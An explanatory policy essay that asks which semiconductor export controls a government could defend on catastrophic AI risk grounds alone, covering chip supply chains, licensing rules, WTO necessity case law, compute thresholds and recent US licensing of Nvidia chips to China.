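# Which semiconductor restrictions a catastrophic AI risk rationale could justify

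## How AI chips are made and what export controls cover

Semiconductor export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain chips, or the machines and software for making them, to certain buyers abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have all tightened their controls since 2019, and the changes have affected China most. Officials have defended the controls on grounds including military advantage, human rights and the strength of their own chip industries. A different rationale is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm, either because someone misuses it for a biological or cyber attack or because a system escapes human control. Which of the controls could a government still defend if that were its only reason?

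The Dutch company ASML makes immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon by shining deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. A factory can use one to make chips for cars, most of which come from mature nodes, meaning manufacturing generations of roughly 28 nanometres (nm) and older. The same machine can print much finer circuits if the factory exposes a layer several times with different patterns, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has used this technique to produce 7 nm chips, including AI chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Refusing to sell the machine therefore holds back both AI chips and car chips, and a government concerned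 only with AI catastrophe would have to justify the effect on car chips.

### From design to data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. American companies dominate design, the first stage of production. Nvidia and AMD design the leading accelerators, and they depend on specialised software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German and American.

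Nvidia owns no chip factory and sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC coats a thin silicon wafer, exposes it to ultraviolet light through a pattern, etches the pattern into the wafer, and repeats the cycle until billions of transistors are in place. The work can take two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. According to the same note, the United States accounted for 12 percent of world chip fabrication in 2022 and made none of the most advanced chips.

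TSMC relies on foreign machines. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features in volume production. Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make tools that lay down and etch away material. KLA, also American, makes the instruments that inspect the result. Lithography also has an American component, because the light-source maker Cymer is in the United States.

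An accelerator computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips, beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, gives SK Hynix of South Korea 53 percent of the 2023 market, Samsung of South Korea 38 percent and Micron of the United States 9 percent. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor into one unit, usually using TSMC's Chip on Wafer on Substrate process.

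The finished accelerators go into servers, which are housed in data centres. By late 2024, a large data centre could hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, at a cost of billions of dollars. The chips provide compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Any buyer with money, electricity and a building can set up a data centre, but a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea carry out the earlier steps. When export controls work, they work because of that concentration.

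### Controlling the item, the use or the buyer

The export bans reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements. The exporter applies for a licence, and the government announces in advance how it will treat applications. For the strictest American controls, the policy is a "presumption of denial". Governments can require a licence for an item, an end use or a named buyer.

Controls on items work through technical thresholds. The Dutch regulation of June 2023, which appeared in the Staatscourant as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence for any lithography machine with a light source below 193 nm, which includes EUV. A machine at 193 nm or above needs one only if it meets two further conditions. It must be able to print features of 45 nm or smaller, on this formula:

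smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. A typical immersion machine uses 193 nm light and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 36 nm, within the limit. A machine without the water reaches an aperture of about 0.93 and a result of 52 nm, which is outside the limit. The second condition is that the overlay error, the misalignment between a new pattern and an earlier one, must be 1.50 nm or less. Multi-patterning fails when successive exposures do not line up. Together, the two conditions cover the immersion machines best suited to advanced chips but not older machines.

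End-use controls restrict exports based on what the buyer will do with them. Under the American rules of October 2022, an exporter needs a licence even for fairly ordinary goods if it knows that they will go to a supercomputer in China or to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. These are the strictest American controls on paper, since they apply to nearly any product, but in practice they depend on what the exporter knows. Harithas and Schumacher of CSIS describe an SMIC factory for advanced chips that is connected by a bridge to another for older chips. An automated track along the bridge could carry wafers between them, so a tool sold to the factory for older chips could be used to make advanced ones.

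The third method is to restrict exports to named buyers. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. It added Huawei in 2019, mainly on grounds of evading sanctions against Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the first Trump administration's policy as mostly targeting named buyers, with controls on technologies and on China as a whole following under President Biden.

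The United States now combines all three. It restricts exports to all of China of equipment that only advanced factories need, while equipment that older factories also use is restricted only for particular uses and buyers. Japan preferred a list of items. In its comment on the draft rules, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC praised that choice as clearer and less burdensome for exporters than an American-style end-use rule.

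### How American rules apply to foreign goods

The oldest principle for applying US export controls abroad is that they still cover American goods when a foreign owner resells them. CSIS's analysis gives the example of a missile that remains American even if its buyer paints a new flag on it. The controls also cover foreign products with enough American content, in most cases more than 25 percent of the product's value.

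The foreign direct product rule goes further and can cover a product with no American parts if the manufacturer used American technology to make it. In 2020 US officials wanted to stop TSMC from producing chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC's factories in Taiwan ran on American equipment, so the officials treated the chips as products of American technology and required a licence. The United States can restrict Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales of HBM from South Korea on the same basis.

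In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, extended them further. A chipmaking tool from any country can now need an American licence if it contains a chip made with American equipment, as nearly every modern tool does. CSIS judged that the rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool from any company, including Chinese ones, although US officials did not expect Chinese firms inside China to obey. The rule mainly puts pressure on allied companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, which cannot risk American penalties.

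BIS exempted 33 countries' exports from the rule, including those of Japan and most members of the European Union, but not South Korea's. It reasoned that a country with equivalent controls of its own did not need American ones. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would put more pressure on allies by imposing the American controls on their exports if they did not adopt matching ones.

### The controls from 2019 to 2024

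The main steps came in this order:

- 2019: The Netherlands began to withhold EUV machines from China. ASML has needed government approval for such sales since that year, as VOA's *Netherlands Soon to Announce Controls on IT Exports to China* (2023) reported, and the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block one of them.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced accelerators, of computers containing them and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also required a licence for Americans who help to make such chips in China, which includes servicing machines there. "Advanced" meant logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, ordinary working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm and below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more.
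- 23 July 2023: Japanese licence requirements took effect for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. They apply whatever the destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out.
- 1 September 2023: The Dutch requirements for the most advanced immersion DUV machines took effect.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote its chip thresholds to include accelerators that Nvidia had adapted for China, and extended the controls to 43 more countries to limit resale.
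- 7 September 2024: The Netherlands brought further types of DUV machine under its licence requirement.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricted HBM for the whole of China, added equipment for making it, widened the foreign direct product rule and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

### The reasons governments gave

In the background section of its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous military systems, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. BIS wrote that China was also using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". It gave much the same reasons for restricting chipmaking equipment. It added that China's policy of military-civil fusion,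 which joins civilian and defence industry, makes it hard for exporters to tell which goods will end up in weapons.

From the start, BIS cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wanted to limit Chinese development of AI for uses contrary to American interests, namely warfare, intelligence and surveillance. The section does not discuss an AI system that escapes human control or one that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. It does discuss weapons of mass destruction, but the mechanism differs from that of catastrophic AI risk. BIS worried that a state's weapons engineers would use fast computers to model nuclear explosions and missile flights, which they could do without language models.

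Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had offered a broader reason, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips. Later American rules came closer to naming AI as the target. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the new thresholds of October 2023 as a way to ensure that the rules covered chips for AI training. Another firm, Squire Patton Boggs, reported that the stated goal of the December 2024 rules was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI and advanced computing. Those summaries identify what Washington wanted to deny China but not what harm it expected to prevent.

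The Dutch government hardly mentioned AI. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the foreign trade minister, announced the new controls in a letter of 8 March 2023, which the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published as *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), or "arms export policy". She listed three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She called the choice of items "surgical" and did not mention AI. Her letter of December 2022, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), mentioned it once, in a description of the American rules.

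Her colleague Micky Adriaansens, the economy minister, told reporters in June 2023 that "the main concern" was use in military products. The explanatory note to the Dutch regulation is slightly broader, because after weapons it also mentions unspecified "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies. A later government could interpret that phrase to include AI catastrophe, though the government that wrote it gave no sign of intending that.

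Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was the most specific. He said the Japanese measure was meant to stop advanced chips from being converted to military use, according to the economy and trade ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023). He denied having any particular country in mind and said that Japan would permit exports as usual where it saw no such risk. Under that test, Japan would permit exports to a chip factory that served only civilian AI laboratories, however dangerous the laboratories' models were.

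Governments can adopt new reasons for existing rules, so this record does not rule out a safety rationale, meaning a case for a restriction based only on lowering catastrophic AI risk. But officials designed the current controls with weapons, surveillance and technological leadership in mind, and there is no reason to assume that a safety rationale would lead to the same restrictions.

### "Small yard, high fence"

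Sullivan also gave the policy its best-known description, "small yard, high fence," meaning that the United States would restrict few technologies but guard those few closely. People have disputed almost ever since whether the restrictions still cover only a few technologies.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China at a consultancy, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that export controls meant for a narrow set of technologies now cover most of the chip supply chain. He points out that the controls covered more than the cutting edge from the beginning. In October 2022 they set the threshold at 16 or 14 nm, which nobody in the industry considered cutting-edge because leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5 nm. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think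 tank, makes a similar criticism of the Biden years, when "the yard kept getting bigger, and the fence kept getting taller". ITIF wants to return to a narrow set of restricted technologies and allow more sales to China outside it.

Harithas and Schumacher present the same additions as fixes, with BIS issuing a new rule in response to each workaround. After the 2022 rule limited the speed of connections between chips, Nvidia cut that speed in its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, a generation of chip that the equipment controls should have kept SMIC from making.

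The repair account fits the A800 well, since China was still buying much the same accelerator under another name. It fits HBM less clearly, because BIS had left HBM out of its China-wide controls in 2022 and was now restricting a new class of product, though one that Huawei needed for its own accelerators. The two accounts are hardest to separate for the manufacturing tools that BIS added in 2024 to make multi-patterning more difficult. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS quotes, most tools for making 7 nm chips can plausibly also make 28 nm chips. A rule strict enough to close the loophole at 7 nm therefore also extends the controls to tools for making less advanced chips.

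## What a safety justification would have to show

No statute or treaty contains a test for export controls that rest on catastrophic AI risk. But legislators and trade judges have often had to decide when a danger justifies a restriction on trade. The five questions below are a composite of their standards, and no legislature or court has adopted them as a set:

1. Does the item feed AI systems that could cause a catastrophe?
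2. Would denying it to a buyer reduce or delay those systems measurably?
3. What share of the item's use is frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day?
4. Would a less costly measure do as well?
5. Does the government apply the rule consistently, including to its own country's sales?

If an item has no link to dangerous AI, or if denying it would change nothing, restricting it has no safety rationale. How much of the item's use is linked to dangerous AI, and what alternatives exist, affect how broad the restriction can be. A government's failure to follow its own rule is weaker evidence against a safety rationale. The government may still be right about the danger, but its inconsistency gives others reason to doubt that the danger motivated the rule.

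### Necessity in American export law

Under the statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Title 50 of the U.S. Code), the United States is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the effect on its economy. The controls must either restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or significantly further American foreign policy.

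Congress also listed more specific dangers, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a pathogen or attack a power grid would fit that list. A system that escaped its developer's control fits less well, since most of the listed dangers involve people who intend harm. A government citing that danger would probably have to rely on the Act's broader wording about foreign policy, or on its clause about items "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat".

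Under the same clause, officials must tailor controls to "core technologies" and other items that could pose such a threat. That is the nearest thing in the Act to a question about share of use, and some arithmetic explains why the share matters. If a fraction *s* of an item's use is frontier AI, then for every unit that a ban keeps from frontier AI, it keeps this many from everyone else:

(1 − s) ÷ s

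If frontier AI accounts for 80 percent of a product's use, a ban denies other users a quarter of a unit for every unit it denies to frontier AI. If the share is 5 percent, other users lose 19 units. A ban could still be justified when the share is low, because frontier AI may depend entirely on something that most buyers want for other purposes. But the government then needs better evidence that the ban works, because other users lose more.

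Congress also recognised that a control imposed by one country alone is generally less effective if buyers can easily get the item from foreign sources. It expected officials to update the list regularly, removing items as well as adding them. If the controls are justified by safety, removal should be routine, because a frontier chip may be of little use for frontier work a few years later.

The statement of policy, however, does not define "necessary", a word that judges in trade disputes have had to interpret more exactly. Its objectives also conflict. Officials may use their powers only to further all of them together, and they include both military superiority and the competitiveness of American companies in world markets. An official could therefore cite the same text to defend either a long list of controls or a short one.

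### The Brazilian tyre case

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids bans on imports and exports. Article XX(b) makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A government that wanted to prevent an engineered pandemic could reasonably claim to be protecting human life.

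In *Brazil* (2007), a ruling on retreaded tyres, the WTO's appeal judges explained what "necessary" means. Brazil had banned imports of these tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones. Dumps of waste tyres can catch fire and harbour mosquitoes that carry disease. The European Communities, which brought the complaint, argued that Brazil should have to show how much the ban would reduce the number of waste tyres.

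The judges accepted a chain of reasoning without requiring a number, provided that someone had tested its links against evidence. If imports stopped, Brazilian drivers would buy new tyres, which last longer, or used Brazilian tyres that local firms had retreaded for reuse. Either way, fewer tyres would become waste. Brazil had also argued that even a marginal contribution could be enough, because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible. The judges disagreed. A ban restricts trade about as much as any measure can, so they would expect it to be capable of a "material contribution" to its aim.

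The same disagreement comes up over AI. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may hold that any reduction in the probability, however small, justifies almost any sacrifice. Under the tyre ruling, the importance of the stakes counts in a restriction's favour, but the government still has to show that the restriction has an effect. "Measurably", in the second of the five questions, should therefore mean with an effect that a government can support with data, a projection or a tested chain of reasoning. The effect need not be immediate. The judges gave measures against climate change as an example of action whose results appear only with time.

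If a measure looks necessary at that stage, the judges compare it with alternatives that restrict trade less, which the complaining country has to name. An alternative counts only if it would achieve the defending country's chosen level of protection and that country could carry it out without prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty. The European Communities suggested landfill, burning the tyres in cement kilns, and recycling. Landfill carried the risks that Brazil was trying to avoid, burning might release toxic chemicals, and recycling could not absorb enough tyres. Disputes over AI chip bans should work the same way, with critics naming a less restrictive measure and the government then explaining why it would protect less.

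A necessary measure can still fail under the opening clause of Article XX. That clause, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, rules out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. The panel that first heard the tyre case found the ban necessary for health. But Brazilian courts had meanwhile allowed companies to import used tyres, and because of those imports the panel found the ban both discriminatory and a disguised restriction.

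American chip policy has a similar problem. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the second Trump administration broadly relaxed controls on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 percent tariff on them. A tariff raises money but does not make a model trained on the chips safer. The government could answer that the H200 is too weak to matter for catastrophic risk, but it would then have to say how powerful a chip must be to matter, and keep to that threshold.

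### Why the security exception is easier to meet

Governments rarely succeed under Article XX. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of WTO rules, counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions by February 2022 and found that two had succeeded. A government defending chip controls would more likely turn to Article XXI, under which a country may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests.

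According to the teaching materials of the Jean Monnet Program (2025), a country may restrict trade on security grounds only if the restriction concerns nuclear materials, concerns traffic in arms or in goods meant to supply a military establishment, or is imposed during a war or another emergency in international relations.

A WTO panel first interpreted the article in *Russia* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing the Russian border directly on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security decision. The United States, a third party in the case, called such a decision "non-justiciable". The panel rejected both arguments and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, noting that the United Nations General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict.

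After that, Russia had little left to prove. It had to identify its security interests in good faith, without relabelling a trade interest as one. Russia had described those interests mainly through a hypothetical question about unrest in a neighbouring country, which the panel accepted as "minimally satisfactory". The measures also had to be plausible as protection for those interests. The panel did not consider how much protection they gave or whether other measures would have disrupted trade less. It left Russia to judge whether its measures were necessary, because the words "which it considers" would otherwise have no effect.

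A government could therefore win under Article XXI without showing that its controls reduce any danger, so a win would not be evidence that they do. This is why the five questions follow the tyre case more closely than the Russian one.

Article XXI may also fit a safety rationale less well than a military one. Chips for a weapons laboratory plausibly count as supplies for a military establishment, but chips for a civilian AI company do not. A government that feared only an accident at such a company would therefore have to argue that it faced an emergency in international relations. The panel defined such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more specifically the government must explain its interests. The panel had no reason to consider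 whether a dangerous technology could qualify.

On 12 December 2022, China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls of that October, in a case known as DS615. It invoked the GATT rules on equal treatment of trading partners and on trade restrictions, among other provisions, along with agreements on investment, intellectual property and services. In a February 2023 letter replying to Taiwan's request to join the talks, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reserved the American position on national security. The case was still pending in January 2026, and the USTR's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, listed no step after February 2023. No WTO panel has yet had to decide whether the controls are necessary.

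### Why governments control compute

Governments could try to restrict other ingredients of AI, such as training data, algorithms or finished models. All of these are information, which people can copy and send. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make compute easier to govern, drawing on earlier work that includes a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues:

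- Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a government can keep a chip from a buyer.
- It is quantifiable, because FLOP counts give a rough measure of what a model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

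The fourth property is concentrated supply, which leaves a government with only a few factories to watch. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

Ansari also doubts that officials can control chips after they are sold. Export controls work as intended only if officials can check who is using a chip, notice shipments through third countries, and prevent a banned buyer from renting the same compute through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of those abilities. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but officials cannot tell from that alone whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

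The properties also become weaker further up the supply chain. A government can find a lithography machine and withhold it, but can only estimate how much compute the machine would eventually produce. That figure depends on estimates of the machine's output, the share of it that would be accelerators, and how many of those would work.

### Efficiency, distillation and compute after training

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and the width of that range makes the effect of a chip ban hard to predict. Suppose that a ban leaves a buyer with 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have, and that efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. With everything else constant, the buyer reaches a given capability late by

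delay in years = ln k ÷ ln a

If the ban cuts the buyer's compute to a tenth, the delay is about 2.1 years when *a* is 3, but just under seven months when *a* is 60. The formula is crude. Growth in the buyer's own chip supply would shorten the delay, while a shortage of chips for experiments might slow its research and lengthen the delay. But on any estimate in the range, a single cut in compute only delays the capability. Someone who defends the ban on safety grounds therefore also has to say what governments or developers would do with the extra time.

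Fixed thresholds become less effective for the same reason. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fast one. Barnett thinks compute controls would become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all of the original training. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across several sites as ways around compute thresholds. A chip ban does little against distillation, because the developer mainly needs access to the stronger model. Limits on who may query that model, and how much, address the problem more directly. Chatham House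 recommends such limits, along with compute thresholds and identity checks for cloud customers.

Developers also use more compute after training than they once did. "Reasoning" models can solve harder problems if they run for longer. If a dangerous task needed so much running time that only large data centres could perform it, a chip shortage would still be a serious obstacle. Otherwise, running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, a chip ban can limit how many copies someone runs, but it can hardly prevent them from running it at all.

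Chatham House concludes that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It also accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. Both findings can be true, because a company can have too few chips and also learn to do more with them. The measured lag of Chinese models is the most direct evidence of how the two effects balance.

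Some of the proposed alternatives are not ready. Ansari quotes an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. A critic of today's chip bans could hardly call them "reasonably available" in the sense of the tyre case. Cloud companies, however, already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to outside evaluation of AI models or to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers. But evaluation requires access to the model, which a foreign developer may refuse, so an alternative that works well at home may not replace a restriction on exports.

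### Supporting controls

Suppose a ban on selling accelerators to a certain buyer passes all five questions. The buyer may respond by making its own. The government could then restrict chipmaking machines as well, even though they aren't used to train models. This is a supporting control, meaning a restriction that is justified only because another justified restriction would fail without it. The restriction on machines would therefore no longer be justified if the accelerator ban stopped being justified.

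Such controls can be legitimate. Brazil banned imports of used tyres as well as retreaded ones, because local firms could otherwise have imported worn tyres and retreaded them. It also required manufacturers and importers to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The appeal judges assessed the whole strategy and called the two import bans "mutually enforcing".

It is hard to say where restrictions justified by catastrophic AI risk should stop. Barnett and colleagues list measures that governments could use for a coordinated international halt to dangerous AI, including tracking chips, watching for new chip factories, restricting EUV machines and silicon wafers, and even limiting sales of personal computers and gaming chips. They do not propose that one country impose all of these, but the list shows how far the reasoning can extend. Nearly every chip starts as a silicon wafer.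 If a restriction were justified whenever it made an accelerator ban work slightly better, a government could restrict wafers, then the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, then the parts of those furnaces, and so on through every earlier input.

A government that wants a supporting control should therefore have to show two things. First, without the control, the buyer could and probably would use the item to get around the original restriction on a scale that matters. Second, no other restriction would close that gap with less harm to unrelated users. These conditions adapt the tyre ruling's requirements of a material contribution and a comparison with alternatives.

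A supporting control usually has less effect the further it is from AI compute in the supply chain. Suppose a country makes 20 percent of its AI compute at home. A restriction on chipmaking machines that halved this production would remove 10 percent of the country's compute. A restriction on a component that blocked only three in ten of the machines stopped by the first restriction would remove about 3 percent, and would probably affect more users who have nothing to do with AI. The exception is a component that has no substitute. If production stops completely without it, it matters as much as the machine, however far back in the chain it is. Because distance alone is a poor guide, the government has to show what the buyer could use instead.

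### Chips for washing machines

Suppose that a government banned exports of the chips that control washing machines and gave catastrophic AI risk as the reason. These chips do not train or run frontier models. If each had 64 kilobytes of memory, storing a one-terabyte model would take more than 15 million of them, and nobody could make them work together at a useful speed. Effectively none of their use is in frontier AI, and denying them to a buyer would delay no dangerous system. Leaving them unrestricted would protect people equally well and cost less. If the government still allowed sales of accelerators, it would also struggle to explain why it restricted these chips.

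A government might instead argue that the broader ban supports the ban on accelerators. A factory that sells appliance chips earns money and trains engineers, and its owner could later use both to make accelerators. There may be some truth in that, but the argument meets neither condition. An accelerator ban would not fail because a chipmaker sold more appliance chips, and restricting machines needed only for advanced production would be a much narrower remedy. A government that wanted to hold back another country's whole chip industry might have military or commercial reasons, and it would have to defend the broader ban on those grounds.

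## AI accelerators and remote access to them

Accelerators are much more closely linked to dangerous AI than washing-machine chips are, because developers train frontier models almost entirely on accelerators. But American rules have mostly judged accelerators individually, by speed, and no single chip can train a frontier model in a useful time. Whether a safety rationale supports those rules depends largely on how many chips a buyer has and what the buyer does with them.

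### How the rules score a chip

American officials measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same.

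In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. It also set a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that threshold, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and left the buyer to connect them. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more therefore needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

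Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below these thresholds. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, and both scores are just below the lower tier. Nvidia cut the number of processing cores but kept fast memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes the chip as optimised for inference (running models) rather than training. The Trump administration still required a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales that August on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds.

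### From one chip to a cluster

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European Union's threshold, in 90 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds.

chips needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000

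A university department with one server of eight H100s would need about 5,000 years for the same run. The danger from training therefore comes from large clusters, and a rule based only on catastrophic AI risk would depend on how many chips a buyer has and what they are used for. The speed of each chip still matters, because a cluster of faster chips can be smaller and easier to hide. By TPP, about 70,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could replace the 160,000 H100s.

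The United States briefly had such a rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required cloud companies to report clusters with fast networks and more than 10²⁰ operations per second, as Ansari describes. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers it evidence that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to deceive officials.

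### Licences for the H200

On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or reduce the factory capacity available to those customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

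Screening remote users could help prevent misuse. The conditions on supply are commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also gave a commercial reason for the sales in BIS's announcement, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 50 percent cap limits quantity, but only in proportion to American purchases. If American customers took 2 million H200s, Chinese customers could take 1 million, enough for six simultaneous training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A proportional cap makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but a government that feared the models themselves would set a fixed limit.

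On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter, which CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts at about 2 percent of its revenue.

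Beijing had already restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Republic World, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government kept most of these chips from Chinese developers. On the assumptions above, 10,000 H200s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month, and 600,000 could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than four weeks.

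### The November rule on clusters abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an accelerator may be able to rent one. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. ByteDance rented them through a Singapore subsidiary that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

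BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could raise suspicion of weapons or military-intelligence uses. However, it did not require a licence for all such rentals.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. BIS reviews applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad,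 if the data centre later starts serving such customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

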